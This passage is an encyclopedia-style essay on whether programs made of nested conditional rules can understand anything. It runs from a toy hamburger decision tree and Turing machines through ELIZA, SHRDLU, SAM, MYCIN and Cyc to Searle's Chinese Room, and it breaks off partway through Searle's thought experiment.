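# Whether a program of nested conditional rules can understand anything

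## Conditional rules, programs and the word "understand"

A conditional rule is an instruction of the form "if condition C holds, do A". Programmers call it an if-statement, and an if-statement inside a branch of another is a nested conditional. Whether a program made of these rules can understand anything is a question in the philosophy of mind. Many people argue that a computer understands nothing, however good its answers look, because it only runs if-statements. The best-known argument for this view is in John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), where he imagined himself following rules for Chinese symbols he could not read. Philosophers and computer scientists have debated the argument ever since, lately in relation to neural networks, which learn from examples and at first sight look nothing like a list of rules.

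The everyday version appears in a forum thread called *artificial intelligence assumptions*, where a newcomer who had looked at some code guessed that an AI is just a loop that tests conditions, like a series of "if" statements. A similar complaint is that AIs are "just math". The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on its page *Aren’t AIs “just math”?*, compares this to calling humans "just biochemistry". The comparison is fair in that naming the parts of a thing does not settle what the whole can do, but it gives no reason to think that a computer does understand.

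The objection depends on two premises, that a computer only runs conditional rules and that no arrangement of conditional rules could understand anything. The first premise is close to true, for reasons that go back to the mathematician Alan Turing. Most of the disagreement is about the second, which is a much stronger claim than saying that some particular program understands nothing. A very small program is enough to show the difference between these two claims.

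### A program that answers one question

Searle took his example from Roger Schank's group at Yale, which in the 1970s wrote programs that answered questions about stories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* identifies the program as the Script Applier Mechanism, or SAM. Searle gives two stories of the kind it handled. In the first, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. In the second, a man orders a hamburger, is very pleased with it, gives the waitress a large tip and pays his bill. Neither story states whether the man ate the hamburger, but anyone who has been to a restaurant will say that the angry man didn't and the pleased man did.

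Schank's program drew on stored information about restaurants. A far cruder program can answer the same question from four facts:

```
if a hamburger arrived:
    if it was burned:
        if the man paid:
            print "I cannot tell."
        otherwise:
            print "No, he did not."
    otherwise:
        if he left a tip:
            print "Yes, he ate it."
        otherwise:
            print "I cannot tell."
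otherwise:
    print "No, he did not."
```

In the angry man's story, the food arrived burned, and he did not pay or leave a tip. Given these facts, the toy program runs three tests and answers "No, he did not." In the pleased man's story, the food arrived and was not burned, and he paid and left a tip. The program again runs three tests and answers "Yes, he ate it." It never receives a sentence of English, so a person has to do the hard part by reading the story and entering the four facts.

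Drawn as a branching diagram, with a test at each fork and an answer at each end, the program is a decision tree:

```
hamburger arrived?
├─ no ──> No
└─ yes ─> burned?
          ├─ yes ─> paid?
          │         ├─ yes ─> cannot tell
          │         └─ no ──> No
          └─ no ──> tip?
                    ├─ yes ─> Yes
                    └─ no ──> cannot tell
```

A lookup table can replace the tests. It is a stored list that pairs every possible input, here a combination of facts, with an output written down in advance. Four yes-or-no facts make 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations.

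| Arrived | Burned | Paid | Tip | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | cannot tell |
| yes | yes | yes | no | cannot tell |
| yes | yes | no | yes | No |
| yes | yes | no | no | No |
| yes | no | yes | yes | Yes |
| yes | no | yes | no | cannot tell |
| yes | no | no | yes | Yes |
| yes | no | no | no | cannot tell |
| no | (eight more rows, one for each combination) | | | No |

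The tree and the table have the same function, meaning that they give the same output for every input. They reach that output differently, because all the table's work was done before the question was asked. The table is also larger, with 16 rows against the tree's five ends, partly because four of its rows cover an impossible case in which the hamburger is burned but never arrived.

In a full tree of conditional rules, where every path runs through every test, each extra test doubles the number of endpoints. Ten tests give 1,024 endpoints, twenty give 1,048,576, and thirty give more than a billion. A tree with twenty or thirty tests would be fast to use, because each answer takes only that many tests, but hopeless to write by hand. Real programs also have memory and loops, but most people probably picture a tree like this when they hear that a computer runs if-statements.

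### What memory and loops add

The toy program runs once from top to bottom and keeps nothing for the next run. Most programs carry some information from one step to the next. A machine's state is everything about its present condition that, together with the next input, determines what it will do. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described a simple machine with three states. Its wheel clicks through three positions, one each second, unless someone stops it with a lever, and a lamp lights in one of the positions. Turing estimated that the computer then working at Manchester had about 2 to the power of 165,000 states, since each possible set of contents in a computer's store counts as a different state.

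Conditional rules make loops possible. A loop is a series of instructions that a machine repeats until some condition holds. In one of Turing's examples, the machine goes to the instruction in position 6707 if position 4505 contains 0, and otherwise continues to the next instruction. If position 6707 is earlier in the list, the machine goes through the same instructions again. Turing compared this to a mother who wants her son Tommy to stop at the cobbler's each morning to see whether her shoes are done. She can ask him every day, or she can put up one notice in the hall that he reads each morning and destroys once he has the shoes.

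Turing had reduced computing to rules of this sort in 1936. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite number of states. Its whole program is a finite list of rules such as "if in state 3 and reading 1, write 0, move left, go to state 5". A state's role in the list defines it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machine* notes, so nobody has to explain what state 3 is.

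Six rules are enough to add any two whole numbers. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* represents a number n by a row of n + 1 ones, with a single 0 between the two numbers, and starts the head on the leftmost 1:

| If in state | and reading | write | move | go to state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | right | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | right | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | right | 3 |
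| 3 | 1 | 1 | left | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | right | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | right | halt |

To add 1 and 1, the machine starts with 11011 on its tape. It erases the leftmost 1, moves right to the gap and fills it with a 1, which leaves 01111. Then it returns to the left end and erases another 1. The three ones that remain stand for 2.

A lookup table for adding numbers below 1,000 would need a million rows, and it would have no row for 1,000 plus 1. The six rules cover every pair of numbers because two of them keep the machine in the same state as long as it reads ones. A decision tree cannot loop like this. If its longest path has twenty tests and each test reads one square, it can read at most twenty squares, however long the number is.

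An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that one can carry out without judgement. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, that whatever an algorithm can compute, some Turing machine can compute too. It follows that every algorithm has a counterpart made only of conditional rules. However, a Turing machine has an unlimited tape, which no real computer has. The thesis also covers only what a machine can compute, so the counterpart may work very differently inside from the original.

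The premise that computers only run conditional rules is nearly right, but it proves less than people expect. It applies to both the hamburger program and a program that proves theorems, so it can't be used to distinguish simple programs from the rest. Anyone who wants to conclude that no program understands needs a further argument about conditional rules as such. Searle recognized this, and said that his reasoning did not depend on the details of Schank's programs and would apply to any Turing machine simulation of the mind.

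### How a program with fixed rules can learn

A program can learn without writing new conditions as it runs, contrary to the forum newcomer's second guess. The toy program answers "I cannot tell" when asked whether a man who paid for a burned hamburger ate it. Suppose it also stores a number, which starts at 0. Whenever someone reports how such a visit ended, one rule adds 1 if the man ate and subtracts 1 if he did not. Another rule replaces "I cannot tell" with "Yes" if the number is above 0 and with "No" if it is below. After a few weeks of reports, the program may well give a different answer than it did on the first day, even though only the stored number has changed.

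Turing took up the same puzzle of how a machine's rules can change when it learns, if they should describe completely how it will react whatever its history. He replied that these rules stay fixed, and that learning changes other rules, which are "of a rather less pretentious kind" and hold only for a time. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because it stays in force while the ordinary laws under it change.

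Neural networks do this on a large scale. A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the products and passes on the result. Often a conditional makes the unit pass on zero if the sum is negative. Researchers have rewritten whole networks as nested conditionals. Training changes the weights but not the program.

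A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt*, published in February 2026, is a tiny but complete one written in 200 lines of Python. It has 4,192 weights, initially random, and its training text is a list of about 32,000 first names. At each of 1,000 training steps, the program takes a name and calculates, for every position, the probability that each of 27 symbols (the 26 letters and an end-of-name marker) comes next. It then shifts each weight slightly to make the actual next symbol more probable. Its predictions start out no better than a random guess among 27 symbols and end up about as good as a random guess among 11. After training, the weights stay fixed. To produce a new name, the program draws a letter according to the probabilities, feeds it back in as input and repeats until it draws the end marker. The names it produces include "kamon",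 "karai" and "vialan".

The 200 lines are the same before and after training. Karpathy writes that the weights come to capture regularities, such as that names rarely have three consonants in a row, but none of the lines contains this one.

Commercial models run the same loop with hundreds of billions of weights. They work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a list of numbers, and its layers adjust that list based on the surrounding text. The numbers for "bat" may at first reflect both animals and sport, then lose the animal part if "baseball" came earlier. After the initial training, developers adjust the same weights using sample conversations and people's ratings of the model's answers.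 *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) stresses that the outcome is "not a table of canned completions". The weights give a probability for every possible next token, even after text that nobody has written before. They do not change while people use the model, so if a chat product seems to remember a conversation, the memory is in its input text or in a separate store.

Karpathy says that whether his model understands anything "is up to you", since the 200 lines of code fully contain the mechanism. He is right about the mechanism, but an untrained copy has the same 200 lines and produces gibberish. The code therefore doesn't show what the trained model has that the untrained one lacks, and someone who rejects the idea of understanding after reading only the code has not examined that difference.

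### Three senses of "understand"

Whether to call this understanding is also less a matter of taste than Karpathy's remark suggests. Keller and Eisenmann point out that the word has no agreed definition. At least three senses are relevant here, and different evidence bears on each.

In the most modest sense, understanding something means answering questions about it well, including in new cases. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) gives a strict version of this definition, in which a language model understands what a user wants if it responds alike to different wordings of one request and differently to different requests. Neither this definition nor the Turing test, in which a judge converses in writing and tries to tell a machine from a person, considers what happens inside the machine. Turing proposed the test to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought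 too meaningless to discuss. He expected that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes of questions.

A more demanding sense of "understand" requires states that are about things, as a belief about Paris is about Paris. Philosophers call this property intentionality. Searle's examples are beliefs, desires and intentions; a vague anxiety with no object lacks it. Syntax covers the shapes of symbols and the rules for combining and replacing them by shape alone, while semantics covers what the symbols mean or refer to. Searle argues that a computer has syntax but no semantics, so it will print "4" when someone types "2 plus 2 equals" without knowing that "4" means four.

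The toy program shows what he has in mind. We could relabel its four facts so that they concern a parcel: it arrived, it was damaged, the customer paid, and the customer sent a note of thanks. We could then change the question to "Did the customer keep it?" and adjust the wording of the answers. The machine would still go through the same tests and branches. Whether those steps concern hamburgers or parcels seems to depend entirely on the people who enter the facts and read the answers. This is a strong point about the toy program, but it would need more support if applied to a program with cameras and a body, or with a detailed internal model of restaurants.

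A machine can give good answers without having a good internal model. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on street directions in Manhattan. Its routes were accurate 99 per cent of the time, but when the researchers tried to reconstruct the map those routes implied, they found invented roads, leaps across Central Park and diagonal lines through the city's right-angled grid. Vafa concluded that the model had no real conception of Manhattan. It may instead have had a mistaken one, since a tourist with a badly mistaken picture of Manhattan still has beliefs about it. Searle allows for this in a note saying that his argument concerns only whether a machine has such states, not whether they are true. Keller and Eisenmann report that *Machine understanding* (2026), by Huili Chen and colleagues, also allows for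 cases like this one, in which a machine can understand on accounts based on ability but not on accounts based on internal models.

The third sense is the conscious feeling of grasping a meaning, which a reader has with a sentence in a familiar language but not with one in an unknown script. Searle came to tie understanding closely to consciousness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that the two can be treated separately. Someone might think that running a program produces understanding without conscious experience, or that a robot could be as conscious as a dog and understand no language.

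Anyone who judges whether a program understands has to say which sense of "understand" they mean, or two people can agree on every fact and still contradict each other. Someone who has watched a model handle hundreds of unfamiliar questions may say that it understands them, while someone who doubts that it feels anything may say that it doesn't. Searle grants that understanding comes in degrees (his French is better than his German), but he holds that a programmed computer has none at all, just like his car and his adding machine. Evidence that a model understands less than a person does, or understands unevenly, doesn't show that it understands nothing.

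The hamburger program has four tests, no memory and no loop. It answers correctly for the sixteen combinations it covers but can't handle anything else. If the man took his hamburger home in a bag, for example, there is no way to enter that fact. The program's states are about hamburgers only because its users interpret them that way, and hardly anyone would say it feels the meaning of "burned". It is about as clear an example as one could write of a program that understands nothing.

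## From rule books on paper to programs said to understand, 1637 to 1979

René Descartes thought that failures like the hamburger program's, in cases nobody had provided for, revealed a machine. In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637) he imagined machines with human bodies and gave two tests for telling them from real people, one of language and one of general competence. A machine might utter words, and even cry out that it was hurt if touched in a certain place, but it could never reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. It might also do some things better than people, but it would fail at others, which would show that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from understanding.

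Both tests rest on the same reasoning. Descartes called reason a "universal instrument" that works in every kind of situation, whereas a machine's parts need a separate arrangement for each action. He thought it "morally impossible" for a machine to have enough arrangements for every situation in life, which in the French of his day meant impossible for practical purposes.

Descartes's argument is about the number of rules, and its weak point is the assumption that each situation needs its own rule. The six-rule adding machine is a counterexample because it has memory and loops, which the clockwork and moving statues Descartes knew lacked in any useful form. All that remains of his argument is the practical question of whether anyone can write a manageable set of rules that covers ordinary conversation.

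In section 17 of his *Monadology* (1714), Gottfried Leibniz imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find "only parts which work one upon another" and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to something without parts. His argument would apply to a machine with any number of rules, however good they were.

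Many people have the same reaction when they first read a program's code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Chinese Room points out that a visitor could also walk through an enlarged brain and would see, at best, squirts of chemicals between the cells. Leibniz could accept that, since he did not think matter perceived anything. But the mill argument cannot show that brains understand and computers don't, because it would rule out understanding in both. The visitor may also be wrong to look for understanding in individual parts. No single part of a real mill makes flour, and someone who looked at the parts one at a time might never work out what the building was for.

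### Turing's rule books

Turing combined the two lines of thought, probably with Descartes in mind. *The Turing Test*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites archival evidence that Turing knew of Descartes' language test when he wrote his 1950 paper.

In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing described a "paper machine", a person who follows written rules using paper, a pencil and an eraser. He had written such rules for chess. The operator looks up what to do, does the sums and writes down a move such as "N–QB7", and need not know how to play chess or even that the symbols relate to a game. Turing proposed an experiment in which a rather poor player in one room plays against either another poor player or the paper machine in a second room. He thought the player might find it quite hard to tell which opponent he had, and said he had done a rougher version of the experiment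 himself.

The idea was less strange then than it sounds now, because "computer" was still a job title. During the war, Turing had written English instructions for human computers who did not need to know what their calculations were for. In his 1950 paper, he used such a person to explain the electronic machine. The human computer follows fixed rules from a book, may not deviate from them, and gets a new book for each new job. Turing admitted that the book was a "convenient fiction", since real human computers remembered what to do. To make a machine imitate one of them, he wrote, one has to ask the person how the work is done and turn the answer into a table of instructions. This is easy enough for long division, but it assumes that people can explain how they do things, and the builders of later programs found that they often can't.

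Turing considered an objection close to Descartes', that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every circumstance. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a faulty signal may show both together. Deciding that it is safest to stop may cause some further difficulty later. Turing agreed that such a complete set of rules can't be written, but he rejected the inference that people are therefore not machines. As he understood it, the argument was that people would be no better than machines if each had a definite set of rules to live by, and that since there are no such rules, people are not machines. The conclusion doesn't follow, just as the fact that a whale isn't a dog doesn't show that it isn't an animal.

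Turing then tried to repair the argument by separating two things that people call rules. A rule of conduct is a precept that someone can be aware of and act on, such as "stop if you see red lights". A law of behaviour is a law of nature applied to a person's body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". The argument becomes valid if it concerns laws of behaviour, because anything without such laws would not be a machine. But then its second premise has no support. People can tell that they have no complete list of precepts, but they can't tell by introspection that no complete laws govern their bodies, and failing to find such laws wouldn't prove that none exist. To illustrate this, Turing described a program he had put on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to work out from the answers what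 it would do with a new number.

This distinction also matters for the everyday objection to computers. An if-statement in a program may be a precept about the program's subject, such as "if the hamburger was burned". It may also be a small part of the machinery, like the test in a neural network that replaces a negative sum with zero. That test isn't a rule about hamburgers, just as the laws governing a nerve cell aren't. So our inability to write down the precepts for sensible conversation doesn't rule out a program that converses sensibly.

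Turing thought it would take too long to write such a program by hand. He guessed that playing the imitation game would take no more than a billion binary digits of storage, and he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people could finish in fifty years if they never threw anything away. He proposed instead to write a program for a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and a lot of blank sheets. He had taught one simple child machine a few things with signals for reward and punishment, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

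In 1956, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy objected that a stored table of replies might pass Turing's test. A science-fiction writer made a more memorable objection by imagining the paper machine enlarged to fill a stadium.

### Fourteen hundred people translate a sentence

Anatoly Dneprov was the pen name of Anatoly Mickevich, a Soviet physicist and former military intelligence officer. In his story *The Game* (1961), Professor Zarubin persuades all 1,400 delegates at a congress of young mathematicians to spend a hot Sunday on the grass in a stadium. Each receives binary numbers from a neighbour, does something trivial to them and passes them on. The narrator keeps only the first four digits, so when he hears 111010 he says 1110 to the girl in front. By the third hour he has handled at least seventy numbers, and the girl gets dizzy and leaves.

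The next day Zarubin asks whether anyone knows Portuguese, and everyone laughs. He tells them that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. One team held the dictionary, another the rules of grammar and a third the program, and together they had done the work of a Soviet computer called the Ural. In the English version of the story, the result is "The greatest goals are achieved through minor but continuous ekkedt". The last word should have been "effort", and the narrator blames the error on the girl from Saratov.

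The delegates decide that the game has proved that machines can't think. One of them, Anton Golovin, objects that they had acted as single switches or neurons, and that nobody believes a single neuron has thoughts of its own. Zarubin replies that the air over the stadium must then have been full of "machine superthoughts", and Golovin sits down. This ridicule doesn't answer Golovin's objection. The story shows that people can carry out every step of a translation without knowing that they are translating, but it doesn't settle whether the whole arrangement understood any Portuguese. Searle's critics made Golovin's point again in 1980.

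The misprint is weaker evidence than it looks. A translator would have noticed that "ekkedt" isn't a word, and nobody in the stadium did. But a rule to look up each finished word in the dictionary would have caught it. When a program of hand-written rules fails, someone can nearly always add a rule that fixes that particular failure.

### ELIZA's keywords and templates

By the time Dneprov's story appeared, researchers had begun writing programs that processed language. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the best known of them, ELIZA, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). ELIZA held typed conversations by following a list of rules called a script. The most famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's remarks into questions.

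*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that scans a sentence for keywords, some of which have a rank. Each keyword has a list of templates that cut a sentence into parts, and each template has rules for building a reply from those parts. The program takes the highest-ranked keyword in the sentence and uses the first of its templates that fits. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) sets out this procedure step by step. Before matching, the program also swaps some words, so that "I" and "me" become "you".

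Suppose someone types "Last night I dreamt about a hamburger". The swap gives "last night you dreamt about a hamburger". Two words are keywords, "I" and "dreamt", and "dreamt" wins because its rank is 4. Its template looks for the words "you dreamt" with any number of words on either side:

| Part | What the template requires | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any words | last night |
| 2 | you | you |
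| 3 | dreamt | dreamt |
| 4 | any words | about a hamburger |

The first reply rule prints "Really," followed by part 4, so the answer is "Really, about a hamburger". ELIZA uses its reply rules in turn to avoid repeating itself, so if the user types the same sentence again, it prints "Have you ever fantasied about a hamburger while you were awake". Nothing in these steps depends on what a hamburger or a dream is. If the user types "I never said I dreamt of anything", the template still fits, with "you never said" as part 1, and the first reply rule gives "Really, of anything".

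When a sentence has no keyword, ELIZA prints a noncommittal remark or returns to something the user said earlier. In the published conversation, the user types only "Bullies", and the program gives a reply that looks insightful, asking whether this has to do with her boyfriend having made her come to the session. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, pointed out that every other reply responds only to the sentence just before it, and that readers supply the continuity themselves. He had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without anyone assuming he knows nothing about boats.

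Weizenbaum, often remembered only for exposing ELIZA, made mixed claims about whether his programs understood anything. He opened his 1966 paper by saying that once someone explains how a program works, its magic crumbles and the observer thinks "I could have written that". He wanted readers to react to ELIZA this way. A year later he argued that nobody fully understands anyone else, so understanding always means understanding well enough for some purpose. By that standard, he wrote, his programs "understood what they were being told". These included a newer version of ELIZA that could do more than chat. A user typed in how to calculate the areas of circles and spheres, then asked for the area of a ball. The program asked whether the ball was a circle, then whether it was a sphere, and then calculated the area. He added that nobody could yet build a program able to understand language in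 general.

The DOCTOR script does not meet even his modest standard. Weizenbaum told users to imagine that they were talking to a psychiatrist, and noted that the replies quickly got worse when they stopped. His secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Her request shows how much people will read into a reply, but she was not looking for the program's mistakes, as a judge in Turing's test would. Anyone can now check this account of ELIZA by trying the original program. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe finding a printout in Weizenbaum's papers in 2021 and getting its roughly 2,600 lines of code to run again in December 2024.

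### SHRDLU's table of blocks

ELIZA has no record of what its words refer to. Terry Winograd, also at MIT, gave his program SHRDLU one. The program kept a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box on it, and a simulated arm that could move them. Winograd published it in 1972 as a computer system for understanding English. One set of rules worked out the grammar of a sentence, another turned it into a goal or a question about the table, and a third worked out how to reach the goal. To clear a block so that the arm could pick it up, for instance, SHRDLU followed a procedure like this:

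```
to clear the top of X:
    if some object Y rests on X:
        move Y somewhere else
        start again
    otherwise:
        stop, because X is clear
```

These are only nested conditionals with a loop, but they work for any pile of blocks. The program could follow a command to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it into the box, and it reported which block it took "it" to mean. When a user told it to grasp "the pyramid" and there were three, it replied that it did not know which one the user meant. It also stored its goals as it worked, so if a user kept asking why it had moved a block, it could answer with each earlier goal in turn until it reached "because you asked me to".

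SHRDLU did more than rearrange the user's words, since its answers depended on the state of the table. But it had only the information about each word that Winograd had supplied. A user could tell it which blocks he owned, and it would then correctly answer questions about them. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and no sceptic about thinking machines, observed in 1977 that the program tested for ownership only by checking whether an object had the label "owned". It had no information about buying, giving or stealing. Simon thought SHRDLU knew which objects were owned but did not understand ownership.

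The program was also less robust than the published dialogue suggested. In a 1991 interview, Winograd said that he had worked through that dialogue line by line, and that the program had only some chance of answering a question from outside it, depending on how close the question was to one he had prepared for. By then he had given up on the approach. In a 1986 book with Fernando Flores, he argued that programs of this kind do not understand language at all.

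### SAM's restaurant script

Schank's group at Yale wanted programs to handle everyday life rather than blocks. Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson held that people follow stories about familiar situations because they already know how such situations go. They called this knowledge a script. The restaurant script has roles (customer, waiter, cook), props such as a menu and a bill, and starting conditions, such as the customer being hungry and having money. Its events come in order: the customer enters, sits down, orders, receives the food, eats, pays, tips and leaves.

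SAM, the program that applied these scripts, first translated each English sentence into a small set of basic acts, such as moving from one place to another, handing something over or eating. It then looked for the matching event in the script. If a story mentioned an order and later a tip, the program found both events in the script and filled in those that normally happen between them. It could therefore report that Searle's pleased man ate his hamburger. A story about a man who storms out without paying requires a different path through the script, in which the customer doesn't eat.

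Unlike the toy program, SAM read the sentences itself. It could also summarise short newspaper reports of car accidents, using a different script. Its builders said it understood stories, and Searle wrote his 1980 paper in answer to such claims.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley who had criticised AI research since 1965, asked how such a program would handle questions that nobody would think to put in a script, such as whether the waitress wore clothes, whether she walked forwards or backwards to the table, and whether the customer ate with his mouth or his ear. Dreyfus argued that a program that can't answer these gives its right answers by a trick. That seems too strong, since a program can have partial knowledge of restaurants, just as a young child can. It is harder to excuse SAM's lack of any measure of how odd an event was, a weakness that Dreyfus reports Schank conceded in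 a talk at Berkeley in October 1977. Spoiled food and a customer who reacted to it by eating the chef were both outside the script, and the program couldn't tell that the second was stranger. Schank also agreed that a computer would need far more than a script to understand a visit to a restaurant.

### MYCIN's medical rules

Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed MYCIN at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on blood infections and meningitis. Its rules look the most like the everyday picture of a computer, and by the end of the decade it had about 500 of them. Under a typical rule, if the bacteria are in the blood with no other known source, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that they are *Bacteroides*.

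To find out which organism a patient had, the program worked backwards, collecting the rules whose conclusions named an organism and checking their conditions. If a condition was unknown, it looked for other rules that could establish it, and it asked the doctor if there were none. If one rule supported a conclusion with a certainty factor of 0.7, on a scale where 1 is certain, and another supported it with 0.6, the program combined them as 0.7 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.88, so each added rule closed part of the remaining gap. If the doctor asked why it needed a fact, the program showed the rule it was trying to apply.

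In a study published in 1979, Victor Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN on ten cases of meningitis. They collected treatment plans for each case from MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, several less experienced doctors and a medical student. Eight specialists from elsewhere judged the plans without knowing where they came from. They rated MYCIN's plans acceptable in 65 per cent of judgements, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for the Stanford specialists and 30 per cent for the student.

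The study shows that a few hundred conditional rules could match specialists on a difficult task. It doesn't show that MYCIN was better than the specialists, because its lead over the best of them was two judgements out of eighty. If understanding means only giving good answers in new cases, which is its most modest sense, this is evidence that the program understood one small area of medicine.

MYCIN could go badly wrong just outside that area. John McCarthy reported in 1984 that, when given a patient with cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommended two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The antibiotic would have killed the bacteria, but the patient would have died of fluid loss long before. William Clancey, who tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, found a related gap inside its own area. One rule barred tetracycline for children under eight because the drug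 collects in growing teeth and bones and stains the teeth, but the program didn't contain that reason. A doctor who knows it can decide to accept stained teeth to save a life, while MYCIN could only apply the rule.

Shortliffe's group claimed that MYCIN gave good advice and explained it clearly, but made no strong claims that it understood anything. Doctors never used it in routine practice. MYCIN had the most impressive results of the four programs, and it is also the clearest example of a program that gives correct answers without containing the reasons they are correct.

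### If people run on rules too

Simon and his colleague Allen Newell denied the sceptic's usual contrast between a machine that follows rules and a person who understands. In *Human Problem Solving* (1972) they modelled human thinking as a production system, a set of condition–action rules with a small working memory. At each step the system finds a rule whose condition fits what is in memory and carries out its action. This changes the memory, so a different rule may fit next. Unlike the rules in a decision tree, these rules have no fixed order.

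Newell and Simon recorded people thinking aloud while they worked on puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. Their model used rules such as "if you know two digits in a column, work out the third" and "if you have just learned something about a letter, look at another column that contains it". In the last column, D + D makes 10, so T is 0 with 1 to carry. The next column is then L + L + 1, so R must be odd. R also appears in the first column, where 5 + G = R, so R is greater than 5 and must be 7 or 9. Newell and Simon analysed one man's recording at length, and a short list of such rules reproduced most of his steps, including some of his detours.

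If Newell and Simon were right about thinking in general, the everyday objection would fail. People understand things, so if their thinking consists of conditional rules, then some arrangement of conditional rules understands. A sceptic might answer that understanding also needs a living brain or conscious experience. That is a respectable position, but it differs from the everyday objection, which treats "it only follows rules" as enough to rule out understanding.

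The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, though. The recordings are of people solving well-defined puzzles, and the rules describe only what they do once they understand the puzzle. A list of rules may also predict a person's steps without being what goes on in his head. But even if Newell and Simon were wrong and people don't think by rules of this kind, that wouldn't prove the objection right, because something else might still understand by following them.

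### Later verdicts on hand-written rules

In 2015, the website Edge asked its annual question, about machines that think, and Schank replied that machines cannot think and would not do so any time soon. He blamed the overselling of systems like MYCIN in the 1980s for ending serious funding for programs that model people. He still preferred copying human thought to what he called fast statistics, so he was not conceding that scripts had been a mistake. But he did not claim that anyone had yet built a machine that understood.

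The largest test of hand-written knowledge was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Lenat concluded from failures like SAM's that people should give a program all the knowledge they take for granted, such as the fact that waitresses walk forwards. He expected that once the program had enough of this knowledge, it would be able to learn the rest by reading. The project's 1990 report, *Cyc*, gives a goal of about 100 million statements of common knowledge. Its 1995 successor, *CYC*, reports that about a million had been entered by hand after a hundred person-years of work.

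It was hard to assign exact probabilities even to simple statements. Lenat (1995) gave the example of the probability that you can see a person's nose but not his heart, which is high, though nobody knows the exact figure. Builders of systems like MYCIN were tempted to make one up, such as 0.99982, and then adjust the fourth and fifth decimal places until one rule overrode another. Because every number can be compared with every other, these adjustments become unmanageable with enough rules.

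By 2025 Cyc's record looked poor. Liu writes in *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, that it took 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars to produce 30 million rules, with no evidence of general intelligence. That is about 15,000 rules per person-year, at under seven dollars each. The effort was similar in scale to the 3,000 person-years that Turing's sixty imaginary programmers would have needed. Customers paid for Cyc mainly to combine databases and retrieve information, which other companies' software also did. It never began to learn on its own in the way Lenat had predicted.

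Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) write in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that the aim of building a comprehensive store of knowledge like Cyc's persists in the field. The paper's 32 authors include several prominent researchers in logic and knowledge representation.

The computer scientist Peter Denning thinks Cyc confirmed that much of what makes people experts "cannot be articulated as propositions", according to *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, the publisher's announcement of his 2026 book *Turing's Mistake*. A virtuoso violinist, for example, can play beautifully but can't tell a pupil how. This would explain a good deal about the programs of the 1970s, because programmers had to build them by asking people what they knew and writing down the answers, as Turing had described. But Cyc's record alone doesn't establish it, because Lenat's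 team may also have written too few rules, or the wrong ones, or lacked a good way of drawing conclusions from them.

Denning extends the argument to language models, which in his view only manipulate words and can't know what the words mean. The violinist example supports this claim less well, because training adjusts a model's weights directly, so nobody has to articulate what it learns. Denning also accepts that neural networks form their own tacit knowledge, which people can't read. To show that such a system still understands nothing, he needs a separate argument, such as the one Searle offered in 1980, that no amount of symbol manipulation amounts to understanding what the symbols mean.

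## Searle's room and the question of who would understand, 1980 onward

Searle tested theories of the mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked that way. To test the claims people made for Schank's restaurant program, he imagined himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and isn't sure he could tell it from Japanese. A second batch arrives, with rules in English for matching its shapes to shapes in the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, for choosing which shapes to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call what he hands back answers.

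The people outside also send him stories in English and questions about them, which he answers in the ordinary way. In time the programmers write such good rules, and he follows them so well, that his Chinese answers are as good as a native speaker's. Someone who saw only the answers would think he knew both languages. He knows that the English stories are about restaurants, but the Chinese ones are still meaningless squiggles to him.

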